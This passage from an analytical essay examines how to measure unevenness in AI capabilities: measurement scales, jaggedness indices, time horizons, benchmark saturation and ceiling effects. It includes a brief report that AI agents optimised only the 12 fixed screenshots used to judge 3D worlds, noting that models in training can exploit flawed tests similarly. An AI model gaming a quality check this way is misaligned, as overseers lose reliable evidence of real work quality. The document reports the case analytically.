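People who expect capabilities to even out can reply that work that is hard to check now can become checkable. Most mathematical proofs are written in ordinary prose, which computers could not reliably verify, but Lean made it possible to check proofs automatically. Developers could do something similar in other domains by paying lawyers to write marking criteria for legal memos and having a second model apply them, or by building a simulated office in which a model practises using portals and answering email.

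The theory of uneven training allows for this. Shu and Wei show that when existing training does nothing for a domain, adding an objective that improves it will give the domain a share of the energy, if the developer gives that objective enough weight. But this assumes that someone can write an objective that improves the domain, which is the hard part.

A test of quality can be exploited, as happened with Mollick's three-dimensional worlds. According to 新智元, the agents turned "polish" into a test in which a new version of a world had to beat the old one in 12 fixed screenshots, with AI judges voting blind. The teams soon learned to improve only what appeared in those screenshots, until the lead agent banned the practice. These agents were not being trained, but a model in training can exploit a flawed test in the same way.

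Feedback also costs money to build, so developers would probably build it for large markets first. Marking criteria for legal memos could be useful to thousands of firms, while a practice version of Georgetown's finance system would be useful mainly to Georgetown. Building in that order would change which domains are weak, but capabilities would still be uneven.

The best evidence for the reply is that Fable fixed the Auden website in minutes once Mollick had said what was wrong. It was able to fix the problems but had not identified them itself. Users make corrections like this all the time, so developers may be able to teach taste from examples even if nobody can write down the rules for it.

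## The view that the answer depends on the scale chosen

Both views so far assume that the gap between two domains has a definite size, which can grow or shrink. Others argue that AI capability has no natural unit like the metre or the kilogram, so "wider" and "narrower" mean nothing until someone chooses a scale.

The argument relies on a distinction that the psychologist S. S. Stevens drew in 1946 between kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. The encyclopedia entry *Measurement in Science* uses the example of the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest), although the difference in hardness between 3 and 4 may be much bigger or smaller than the difference between 8 and 9. An interval scale, such as Celsius, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has both equal steps and a true zero.

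Comparing the sizes of two gaps generally requires at least an interval scale. If capability scores are only ordinal, any rescaling that preserves their order is as legitimate as the original. A claim that is true on one of these scales and false on another is then partly about the scale, and *Measurement and Measurement Theory* notes that science has little use for such claims.

### Four measures of capability

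Lewis (2026) argues in the Effective Altruism Forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that none of the usual measures of AI has units that each represent the same amount of capability.

Percentage scores are the simplest scale. A higher score usually means a better model, but as the FrontierMath example showed, a percentage point does not always represent the same amount of capability. The practical value of a point also depends on the task. An autopilot may be useless until it is right almost every time, while a system that made scientific breakthroughs would be transformative even if most of its attempts failed.

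Elo ratings, which chess players use, turn wins and losses into numbers that predict future results. They have a real unit because they are a rescaled version of playing strength, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any opponent. Researchers can rate AI models the same way by treating each benchmark question as a game that the model wins or loses. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1, so it is twice as strong as a model that scores 33%, which has odds of 1 to 2. However, this measures only strength at winning. A model that beats another on a coding test 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to 1, but a small and very reliable advantage could produce that result. Lewis observes that chess engines never lose to people partly because they don't blunder, which is only one part of being good at chess.

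In the Epoch Capabilities Index, the size of a step comes from the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues assume. They also tried a straight line cut off at both ends, and it fitted the data just as well. Lewis considers this a minor problem, since a different curve would leave the broad trend much the same. A more serious problem is that the method assumes the same curve for every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching it. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles and science questions should share a curve, and without that assumption the scores give only an order. This matters especially for jaggedness, because comparing domains means comparing very different kinds of benchmark.

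Time horizons seem a more promising scale because minutes have a true zero, but equal differences in minutes may not be equal differences in capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If minutes measured capability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder, so each doubling of the horizon may be an equal step in capability. On METR's tests, a doubling corresponds to solving about six percentage points more of the tasks. A task's length also depends on who does it. METR's own engineers did some tasks from the organisation's code about ten times faster than the outsiders it timed.

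However, the data do not require counting doublings. Someone could insist that time is what matters, and that people and machines really do improve exponentially. Lewis finds this implausible but treats it as a matter of interpretation.

### One set of results, two conclusions

Suppose that over a year AI's time horizon rises from 60 to 240 minutes in domain A and from 2 to 16 minutes in domain B.

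| Comparison | Start of year | End of year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 58 minutes | 224 minutes | Wider |
| A divided by B | 30 | 15 | Narrower |
| Horizon of at least 10 minutes | A only | Both | Closes |
| Horizon of at least 2 hours | Neither | A only | Opens |

The time horizon in domain A doubled twice, while the time horizon in domain B started lower and doubled three times. The gap between the domains widened when measured in minutes but narrowed when measured in doublings.

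Whenever both domains improve and the stronger one stays ahead, one order-preserving scale will show the gap widening and another will show it narrowing. In the example above, the gap widens if the scale is stretched between 60 and 240 minutes, the part that only A has just covered, and narrows if it is stretched between 2 and 16 minutes. The gap narrows on every scale only if the weaker domain improves while the stronger one stands still or gets worse. AI models will rarely meet this condition, because they usually improve in most domains at once. Nielsen (2015), in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, gives a similar condition for groups of school pupils.

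Some conclusions hold on every order-preserving scale, such as that domain A is ahead of B at both dates. The lag between the domains in reaching a fixed standard is also the same on every such scale, because rescaling gives the standard a new number without changing when AI reached it in either domain. Suppose A reached 2 minutes three years before B did, and 16 minutes two years before B did. The lag has shrunk from three years to two, whether people count minutes or doublings.

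But this works only if the two domains share a scale. If the coding score comes from one benchmark and the vision score from another, anyone can rescale one without changing the other, so even the claim that a model is better at coding than at vision depends on the scales chosen. Rescaling doesn't change the order of models within each domain or the dates on which they pass each domain's own standards. A lag between those dates is informative only if there is some other reason to think the standards are comparable.

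### Lessons from school tests

Economists have had the same argument about children's test scores. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, studied reading scores in the United States. In one survey, the gap between black and white children grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. (A standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary.) Bond and Lang could make this growth disappear or double by rescaling the scores without changing their order.

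They illustrate the problem with a test of three skills that children learn in order. If the skills are reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading, the last one matters most. If they are literacy in English, literacy in Latin and fluent conversation in Latin, the first one matters most. A child who has mastered the first two skills would score 2 on either test.

Nielsen found that a gap at a single date is much more robust to the choice of scale than a change in the gap. The true scale would have to differ from the published one by at least two standard deviations at some point to reverse one reading gap between black and white pupils, but a difference of 0.15 standard deviations could be enough to reverse the trend in a reading gap between richer and poorer pupils. This suggests that claims about where AI is weak today are safer than claims that its weak domains are falling further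 behind. However, the pupils took the same test, whereas AI is tested differently in each domain.

Nielsen also warns against giving up on measurement. A student who scores 1500 on the SAT, an American college admissions test, is surely closer to one who scores 1510 than to one who scores 1000. Lewis similarly concedes that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the gap between Iceland and the United States, even though democracy has no natural unit either.

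Some scales are less believable than others. If A had risen only from 60 to 61 minutes while B rose from 2 to 50, the gap could still widen on some scale, but that scale would have to count the one extra minute in A for more than the 48 extra minutes in B. The original example is harder to settle because minutes and doublings are both reasonable scales.

### Which people and which domains

Even with a perfect unit of measurement, researchers would still have to choose whom to compare AI with. Lewis imagines a bat scientist who finds humans very jagged, with astonishing vision and atrocious sonar. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that people differ so much in education, culture and tools that "human level" has no fixed meaning.

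*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with children of different ages on tasks modelled on an IQ test. Relative to seven-year-olds, the model's acquired knowledge was 7.3 standard deviations above its visual and abstract reasoning. Relative to 13-year-olds, the difference was 6.1. The model's raw results varied slightly between the two age versions of the test, which accounts for some of the change. But its raw working memory scores were perfect in both versions, and they were 5.3 standard deviations above the average for seven-year-olds and 4.7 above the average for 13-year-olds.

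Many comparisons use different reference groups for different domains. A chart in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares AI with experts on graduate science questions, but for household robots it sets the human score at 100% because people do such chores routinely. The chart includes a note against comparing scores across rows. If it also used ordinary adults for the science questions, AI's lead there would look larger and its profile more uneven.

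In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose using the whole world's population as the reference group. They started with difficulty scales on which each level was meant to be ten times rarer among people than the one below. They then had language models use results from school and reasoning tests to estimate how everyone in the world would do. Moving up one level made success about 32 times rarer for the volume of material in a task, about five times rarer for knowledge, and hardly rarer at all for comprehension. A two-level lead would therefore be far larger for volume than for comprehension. These figures are rough, because the estimates matched real results closely on one set of reasoning tests but much less well on an international test of mathematics and science.

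The list of domains matters as much as the scale. Suppose a model's coding score rises from 60 to 70 and its vision score from 30 to 50, on a scale that makes the two scores comparable. The gap falls from 30 points to 20. But suppose the vision score is the average of scores for reading charts, which rose from 30 to 70, and tracking moving objects, which stayed at 30. If these count as separate domains, the gap between best and worst grows from 30 points to 40, even though the model and the scale are the same.

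Researchers often have to choose how finely to divide capabilities. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) started with 18 mental capabilities. They dropped two because the AI raters disagreed about which test questions required them. They then merged the other 16 into eight domains by grouping capabilities that the same questions tended to require, even if those capabilities were conceptually different. A stricter rule for merging would have left more domains, and different questions could have produced different groups.

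People also leave domains out. IQ tests avoid specialised knowledge, which Lewis thinks makes human abilities look more even than they are. As he understands it, Epoch AI ignores vision benchmarks when scoring models that cannot take in images. That is reasonable for judging how well a model reasons, but it hides a severe weakness from anyone who needs it to process images.

### Letting a purpose choose the scale

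One reply is that people usually have a reason for asking about unevenness, and that reason can determine which scale to use. Economists, for example, measure preferences in money by asking how much would make up for losing something. In *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average amount of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. After they corrected for measurement error, the gap between Black and white students was roughly constant from year to year.

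An employer who wants to know whether AI can replace a worker can also start from the outcome. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees which capabilities mattered most in their work, and used the answers to weight AI systems' abilities. The employer must also decide how much strengths make up for weaknesses. Suppose a job needs two capabilities equally, and a model improves from 9 to 16 on one but stays at 1 on the other. If strengths fully compensate, the model's suitability is the ordinary average, which rises from 5 to 8.5. With the geometric mean, the researchers' default, it rises from 3 to 4. If the weaker capability is a bottleneck, suitability stays at 1 despite the improvement.

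This gives a score for one kind of job, but Prunty and colleagues say it does not show whether a system is good enough to do the job. To judge that, the employer needs a standard for each task. In the time-horizon example, the gap has closed for an employer who needs ten-minute tasks done in both domains, but it has opened for one who needs two-hour tasks done.

The employer also has to measure the outcome, because capability scores may not track it. A longer time horizon may not be proportionally more valuable, even though labour is paid by the hour. Lewis notes that as horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR went from finding that AI slowed software developers by about 20% to finding, with many caveats, that it sped them up by about 20%. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, since money is at least a natural unit of economic value.

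The reply works best for hazards such as a cyberattack in which AI must manage several steps. The danger then depends on when the weakest necessary skill becomes good enough, and rescaling the scores cannot change that date. But someone has to know what "good enough" is for each step, and a badly chosen threshold would only move the uncertainty from the choice of scale to the choice of threshold.

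A specific purpose can therefore settle the question if it determines which domains count and which observable outcome to compare across them, such as money saved or the date a task becomes possible. This doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether AI in general is becoming more even, because they would still have to decide how much weight to give programming relative to recognising faces.

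Even without a natural unit of capability, proponents of the other two views can check whether the lag between fields is shrinking by measuring it in months or years. They would need to agree in advance on comparable standards, such as matching a typical professional in each field.

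## Statistics for measuring spread across unlike benchmarks

Anyone who wants to track a profile over time needs a number for each model that rises as the profile gets more uneven. Producing one takes two steps: putting the scores on a common scale, then summarising how far apart they are. The second step is usually a standard deviation. For N domains with values v₁ to v_N and an average of v̄, it is

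SD(v) = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²]

Most of the disagreement between measures comes from the first step.

### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use human ability as the common scale. If a model scores xᵢ on a task where people average μᵢ with a standard deviation of σᵢ, its value for that task is

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

The fraction is a z-score, the number of human standard deviations by which the model is above or below the average person. The rest of the formula clips this score, so with C = 3, a model 40 standard deviations above the human average counts as only 3 above. Without clipping, a single superhuman skill could outweigh all the others.

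The jaggedness index is J = SD(z′). It runs from 0 to C, and it is 0 for any model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything. The trend is ΔJ, the index for one generation minus that of the previous generation.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. The maths test is AIME 2025, a 15-question competition for strong school pupils, and the visual test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of coloured-grid puzzles.

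| | Human average | Human SD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| AIME 2025 z-score | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| ARC-AGI-1 z-score | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z-score | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. It fell by about 0.6 because the newer model improved much more at the puzzles than at maths, so by this measure Gemini became smoother.

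Morris and colleagues call the example illustrative and don't endorse the two benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also partly determined the result, because a perfect AIME score is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average and Gemini 2.5 Pro was already at 1.99. Progress in maths alone could have raised J to at most 1.76, while progress on the puzzles alone could have cut it to 0.21.

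The baselines don't match either, since the maths baseline comes from competitors and the puzzle baseline from a broader group. If the maths baseline had come from ordinary adults, both models would probably have hit the cap of 3 in maths, and J would have gone from 2.01 to 1.27.

Clipping causes a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose a model is 4 standard deviations above the human average at law and 10 above it at chess. Clipping reduces both values to 3, so J for these two domains is 0. As more domains pass the cap, J moves towards zero, however much the scores above the cap differ. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the cap is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to the 99th or 99.9th percentile of people (2.3 or 3.1 standard deviations). That would make the cap easier to interpret, but J would still shrink.

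An IQ test already has the human averages and standard deviations needed to compute J. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave parts of the Wechsler adult intelligence test to six models from around 2024. Human scores on each part average 100, with a standard deviation of 15. Claude 3 Opus scored 138 for verbal comprehension, 150 for working memory and 52 for perceptual reasoning, which gives a J of 2.73 with a cap of 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145, 145 and 81, which gives a J of 2.01. J fell only slightly between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, from 2.70 to 2.67.

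A weaker model can have a lower J than a stronger one. Gemini 1.5 Flash has a J of 2.35, while the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro has a J of 2.77, because Pro was much better verbally but both scored only 50 for perceptual reasoning.

### One series of models, three answers

Nobody appears to have published J for a longer run of models, and Morris and colleagues leave this to future research. The closest results are a second set from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues, who wrote 428 harder questions and gave them to six Gemini models. The questions form nine tests. One covers rare vocabulary, and four involve matching or reordering strings of up to 1,600 digits and letters. Two pose the same kind of algebra puzzle, one in words and the other in pictures. The last two involve completing visual patterns and spotting what is missing from an image.

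These tests have no human averages, so J is unavailable, but other measures of spread are. The simplest is the standard deviation of the percentage scores. Another is the median absolute deviation, or MAD, which Morris and colleagues mention as an alternative to clipping but don't work out:

MAD = median of |vᵢ − median(v)|

The median absolute deviation is the median of the distances between each domain's score and the median score. A single extreme score has little effect on it.

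The third measure is the standard deviation of the log-odds, SD(ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))), where pᵢ is the share of questions answered correctly. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so a common fix is to add half a right answer and half a wrong one to every test. The table gives all three measures, calculated from the published accuracy scores without correcting for guessing.

| Gemini model | SD, percentage points | MAD, percentage points | SD, log-odds |
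|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 19.4 | 11.1 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 Pro | 20.0 | 10.7 | 1.15 |
| 2.5 Flash | 16.6 | 18.9 | 1.22 |
| 2.5 Pro | 15.3 | 10.3 | 1.33 |
| 3.0 Flash | 9.8 | 1.6 | 1.03 |
| 3.1 Pro | 8.1 | 0.5 | 1.06 |

In percentage points, the standard deviation fell by more than half and the MAD fell almost to zero. In log-odds, the spread grew for four models, then dropped and ended close to where it began.

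The MAD is the most misleading of the three here. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 97% on seven tests, so the typical distance from the middle score is tiny. On the other two, visual patterns and missing objects, it scored only about 80%. The MAD ignores them because they are a minority, but a few weak domains among many strong ones are exactly what people mean by jaggedness. (With only two domains, the MAD and the standard deviation are always equal, so Morris and colleagues' example could not have shown the difference.)

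The log-odds figures depend heavily on how perfect scores are adjusted. Gemini 3.1 Pro got everything right on four tests of 18 questions each. Adding half an answer to both the correct and incorrect counts gives odds of 37 to 1 on each of those tests, whereas a perfect score on the 184-question vocabulary test would become 369 to 1. If perfect scores count as 99.9% instead, and the other scores stay as they are, the spread nearly doubles between the first model and the last, from 1.13 to 2.21. The data can't show which adjustment is right, because a model that fails one time in 20 and one that fails one time in 1,000 could both get 18 out of 18.

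Log-odds are also comparable across benchmarks only if the benchmarks respond equally to ability, but the slopes of Epoch AI's fitted curves differ between benchmarks. If a model's ability is one unit above the difficulty of two benchmarks with slopes of 1 and 3, its log-odds are 1 and 3, so it looks uneven even though its ability exceeds both difficulties by the same amount.

Dropping saturated tests, which no longer separate models, is useful for ranking models but distorts measures of jaggedness because it removes the domains where a model is strongest. Without its seven near-perfect tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have two remaining scores, 80.0% and 79.6%, and would look almost perfectly even. To identify saturated tests, *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses the share of leading models that score within a set distance of a benchmark's ceiling, such as five percentage points. *The Growing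 Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) divides the spread of models' scores on an old benchmark by their spread on a newer one, and treats a ratio below 0.2 as a warning of saturation.

Correlation can't replace a measure of spread either. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes correlating a model's profile under different conditions to see whether its pattern of strengths and weaknesses holds. In one of its examples, scores of 80, 75, 70 and 85 all fall by half. The correlation is perfect even though the standard deviation has also halved.

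### Time horizons and lags

Time horizons avoid percentages. If Tᵢ is the horizon in domain i, the spread is SD(log₂ Tᵢ), measured in doublings. In the earlier example, where the horizons grew from 60 and 2 minutes to 240 and 16 minutes, the spread falls from 2.45 doublings to 1.95. The spread would be the same in hours, because changing the unit shifts every logarithm by the same amount.

The data are expensive because someone has to time skilled people on tasks of many lengths in every domain. The measure also assumes that longer tasks are harder. This is reasonable for software but not for recognising a face, which takes a moment whether the photograph is clear or blurred. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its horizon is an extrapolation.

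A lag needs only dates. If tᵢ(s) is the date when the best model first met standard s in domain i, then

lag(s) = latest tᵢ(s) − earliest tᵢ(s)

A model's scores after it passes the standard don't affect the lag, so ceilings don't matter as long as the test can measure performance at that standard. A single lag can't show a trend, so researchers need a second standard, such as a top professional's score, to tell whether lags are shrinking.

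Lag is hardest to measure when some domains have not yet met the standard. Suppose AI matched typical professionals in one field in January 2024, in another in September 2024, and in a third not at all by December 2026. The lag between the first and last fields is at least 35 months, but leaving out the third because it has no date would give a lag of eight months. The dates also depend on when somebody ran the test, so a field can seem to lag because nobody tested it earlier.

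### Rating what each question demands

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical agents that both average 62.5% over six tasks. The first scores above zero on every task, and its results have a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 0.016. The second fails two tasks completely and has a variance of 0.203, so the first looks more general. However, an agent can have a small standard deviation and still fail a task completely.

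Sorting the questions by subject and difficulty reverses this. The first agent gets every question in one of the four subjects wrong, while the second is reliable on easy questions and fails mainly on hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that a general agent is one that can solve all tasks up to some level of difficulty. A plot of its success rate against difficulty would drop in a single sharp step. They define capability as the area under that curve, and generality as how narrow the range of difficulty is over which the curve falls. Both measures require a difficulty rating for every question.

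*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which rates each question on 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and the last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

Levels start at 0, for no demand, and the written guidelines go up to "5 or above". Higher levels correspond to questions that fewer people could answer correctly. A random group would need about 1,000 people to have a 95% chance of including someone who could answer a level-3 question, and about 10,000 for a level-4 question.

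GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of these questions, its agreement with the ratings that five people reached after discussion averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good.

To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability on scale i, aᵢ, is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. The spread of its profile is the standard deviation of these abilities across scales, SD(aᵢ).

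Ability scores have an advantage over percentage scores because they don't depend on how many questions a benchmark has at each difficulty level. For knowledge of natural science, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability score of 4.3 and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower the percentage to below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each difficulty level would be the same.

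An ADeLe profile also doesn't depend on which other models researchers have tested. The ADeLe Team contrasts this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, whose scale can shift as new models and benchmarks are added to the fit. The team notes that time horizons resemble ADeLe's scale for how long a task takes, and argues that this dimension alone explains much less than all 18 together.

But ADeLe also has a ceiling. Its scales are open-ended, but the battery has few very hard questions, and the best models often succeeded at level 5. To make each curve eventually fall, the researchers assume a success rate of zero at level 20 and give that point half the weight in the fit. Ability estimates above 5 therefore depend heavily on this assumption. Romero and colleagues' estimates also suggest that a level does not mean the same thing on every scale.

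The first version is also text only, so it can't measure the visual weakness that dominates Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' results. It has only about 300 questions, which mainly test social understanding, and it covers 15 models, up to OpenAI's o1.

The AI Capability Indicators from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, are broader. They describe levels of AI capability in nine domains, including vision, manipulation and robotics. But experts assign the levels by judgement, so a change in spread could reflect a change in their opinions, and there is no count of right and wrong answers to check it against.

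### The measures compared

| Measure | Data needed | Effect of a ceiling | Effect of adding a domain | Human baseline needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | Model scores; human averages and SDs | Falls to zero once every score passes the cap | Rises if the domain is far from the average, otherwise falls | Yes |
| MAD | Scores on one scale | Near zero once most domains reach the ceiling | Usually small | Only if the scale is human |
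| SD of log-odds | Numbers of right and wrong answers | Infinite at 100% unless corrected, then depends on the correction | As for J, but steep benchmarks count for more | No |
| SD of log time horizons | Tasks of many lengths in each domain | Unreliable beyond the longest tasks | As for J | Yes, as working times |
| Lag | Dates of meeting a standard | None if the test can register the standard | Stays the same or grows | Yes, for a human standard |
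| SD of ADeLe abilities | Answers to rated questions | Relies on assumptions beyond the hardest questions | As for J, but small with 18 scales | Only to define the levels |

For any measure based on a standard deviation, adding a domain to the existing N increases the spread only if the new score is more than √((N + 1)/N) standard deviations from the current average. That threshold is 1.22 standard deviations with two existing domains and 1.03 with 18. Adding several domains where a model scores near its average can therefore make it look smoother, even if its worst weakness is unchanged.

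No measure in the table is best for every purpose. J is the easiest to interpret while models are still near the human range, and lags are more useful once models are far beyond it. For benchmarks without human data, reporting the spread in both percentage points and log-odds at least shows when the trend depends on the scale.

### Few domains and missing scores

Chance errors in scores make a profile look more uneven than it is. A model that gets half of all questions right will score anywhere from about 28% to 72% on an 18-question test. Over nine such tests, a perfectly even model would show a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points through luck alone. Subtracting the expected effect of luck corrects for this:

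true variance ≈ observed variance − (1 − 1/N) × average squared standard error

For the Gemini series, correcting for sampling noise reduces the first model's standard deviation from 19.4 points to 17.4 and the last model's from 8.1 to 7.6. Most of the fall between the two models is therefore not sampling noise, though much of it may still come from the ceiling.

The small number of domains matters more. Suppose the domains are a random sample from a much larger, normally distributed set. With nine domains, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.7 to 1.9 times the estimate (which divides by N − 1 instead of N, as is usual for samples). With 18, it runs from 0.75 to 1.5 times. With two, as in Morris and colleagues' example, it runs from 0.45 to 32 times, so the example can't support any conclusion about Gemini's abilities in general.

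When two models have taken the same tests, researchers can estimate the uncertainty in the change in spread between them. They draw domains at random with replacement, keep both models' scores for each domain together, and recalculate the change thousands of times. This method needs more than two domains, because with only two, about half of the draws would pick the same domain twice and give both models a spread of zero.

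Leaving out one domain at a time is cruder but often more revealing. The spread of the Gemini models' log-odds stays roughly level from the first model to the last with the vocabulary test included, but nearly doubles without it, from 0.51 to 0.94. The first model was already excellent at vocabulary and mediocre at everything else, so that test supplied most of its spread. In percentage points, the spread still falls without the vocabulary test, from 12.7 to 8.4.

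None of these methods accounts for a biased choice of domains. If nobody includes physical skills, resampling the other domains won't show how much those skills would have changed the answer.

Missing scores can create the same bias for individual models. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also tested OpenAI models, but o1-mini and o3-mini can't take in images and so have no visual scores. The spread of their remaining scores would make them look more even than they are. A fair comparison requires either using only the tests that every model took, and stating that this excludes vision, or counting the inability to take in images as a failure.

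If a model could have taken a test but nobody ran it, researchers might predict the missing score from the model's other scores. A method that assumes one general ability will predict a typical profile for a model of that strength, which hides whatever is unusual about the model. Adding random errors as large as the method's usual ones to the predictions, and repeating the spread calculation many times, gives a range that better reflects the uncertainty.

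That range should be wider for models with few results. *The Price of Intelligence* estimates one capability number for each model from an incomplete table of scores. The explained share of variation in the standard errors rose from 13% to 69% when the analysis included the number of scores per model. New models often have the fewest scores, so the latest point in a trend may be the least certain.

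## How benchmark ceilings and replacement distort the trend

Even a good measure of spread can give the wrong trend if scores approach the maximum or researchers change the benchmarks. Domains seem to converge when researchers keep the same benchmarks for years and scores near the ceiling. If researchers then switch to harder benchmarks, weaknesses can appear in models that haven't changed.

### A gap that never changes

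Suppose scores on a coding test and a vision test rise with a model's capability along the same S-shaped curve, except that the vision test is two log-odds units harder.

| Capability | Coding | Vision | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2% | 10 | 2 |
| 0 | 50% | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 46 | 2 |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 10 | 2 |

The gap rises from 10 points to 46 and then falls back to 10, although the relation between the two domains stays the same. A study that ended at the third row would find divergence, and one that started there would find convergence.

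The false convergence begins once the coding and vision scores add up to more than 100%. If p is the coding score and q the vision score, the gap between them changes at a rate of (p − q)(1 − p − q) as capability rises, which is negative past that point. A shrinking gap in percentage points is then weak evidence of convergence unless the gap in log-odds also shrinks, which it hardly did in Galatzer-Levy and colleagues' Gemini results.

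Log-odds fix the problem only if a perfect model would score 100%. If a tenth of the coding questions are faulty, so even a correct answer earns nothing, the coding score in the last row of the table drops from 98% to 88%. That matches the vision score, so the domains look equal on any scale. If capability then rises by one more unit in both domains, coding reaches 89% and vision 95%, and the weaker domain appears to be ahead.

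Akhtar and colleagues cite an example of such faults. OpenAI found that many of the tasks that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, had automatic checks that rejected working solutions.

### Counting saturated benchmarks

Two 2026 counts of saturated benchmarks differ widely, mainly because they define saturation differently. Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, while *The Price of Intelligence* found it in three of 64.

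Akhtar and colleagues use an index of how tightly the leading models' scores bunch together:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. S is 1 if the five models tie and close to 0 if they differ by much more than chance would explain. The 29 saturated benchmarks have an S of at least 0.7, and 14 of them reach 0.9.

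Akhtar and colleagues use an unusual standard error in this formula, replacing the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a 400-question test and the fifth-best scores 91%. Their method treats the test as if it had 20 questions and gives an S of 0.78, which counts as saturated. Using all 400 questions gives 0.007, which falls in the lowest of their five categories. When they used the full number of questions on their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% remained in the same category. The figure of nearly half therefore depends heavily on this choice.

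The index also takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark can count as saturated even when every model does badly. With top scores of 24% and 20% on the same 400-question test, S is 0.91. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and admit that it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. The difference matters a lot for trends because scores on a stagnant test still have plenty of room to rise.

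*The Price of Intelligence* instead counts a benchmark as saturated once half of the models in the top tenth by estimated capability score within five percentage points of 100%. HellaSwag, a test of common sense, reached this threshold in 2023, followed by the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark in 2025 and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition in 2026. The number of saturated benchmarks falls to one with a two-point margin and rises to six with a ten-point margin. However, a benchmark could never count as saturated under the five-point rule if faulty questions kept every model below 94%.

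The second definition is closer to what causes false convergence, but it identifies the problem late. In the example above, the percentage-point gap began to shrink when the coding score was only 73%.

Akhtar and colleagues found saturation in 43% of benchmarks up to two years old and 55% of those older than five years, a difference that could be due to chance. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

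### Bunched scores can look like specialisation

When leading models bunch together near a ceiling, their scores on different benchmarks also become less correlated. Statisticians call this range restriction. If V is the variance in models' true scores and E is the variance due to chance, two tests of exactly the same ability have a correlation of

r = V/(V + E)

On two hypothetical 200-question tests, models at first average 50% and their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Chance adds only about 3.5 points of error, so the correlation between the two tests' scores is about 0.95. Later, the leading models average 95% and their true scores have a standard deviation of one point. Chance error is now about 1.5 points, and the correlation drops to 0.30.

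A model's rank on one test now barely predicts its rank on the other, but this may reflect a narrower range of scores rather than specialisation by developers. A narrower range could also explain a weakening general factor. Studies that include only the best few models narrow the range too, even when scores are not near a benchmark's ceiling.

Researchers can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the share of each test's variance that isn't due to chance. Here that share is also 0.30, so the corrected correlation is 1. But when scores are this close together, a small error in estimating that share changes the result a lot.

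### Harder tests create weak domains

Replacing a saturated test causes the opposite error. Suppose that when coding reaches 98% in the first example, researchers switch to a coding test that is four units harder. The same model now scores 50% at coding and 88% at vision. Coding seems to be 38 points behind vision, although it is still two units stronger. Researchers tend to replace tests first in the domains where models have improved most, so this error often affects the strongest domains.

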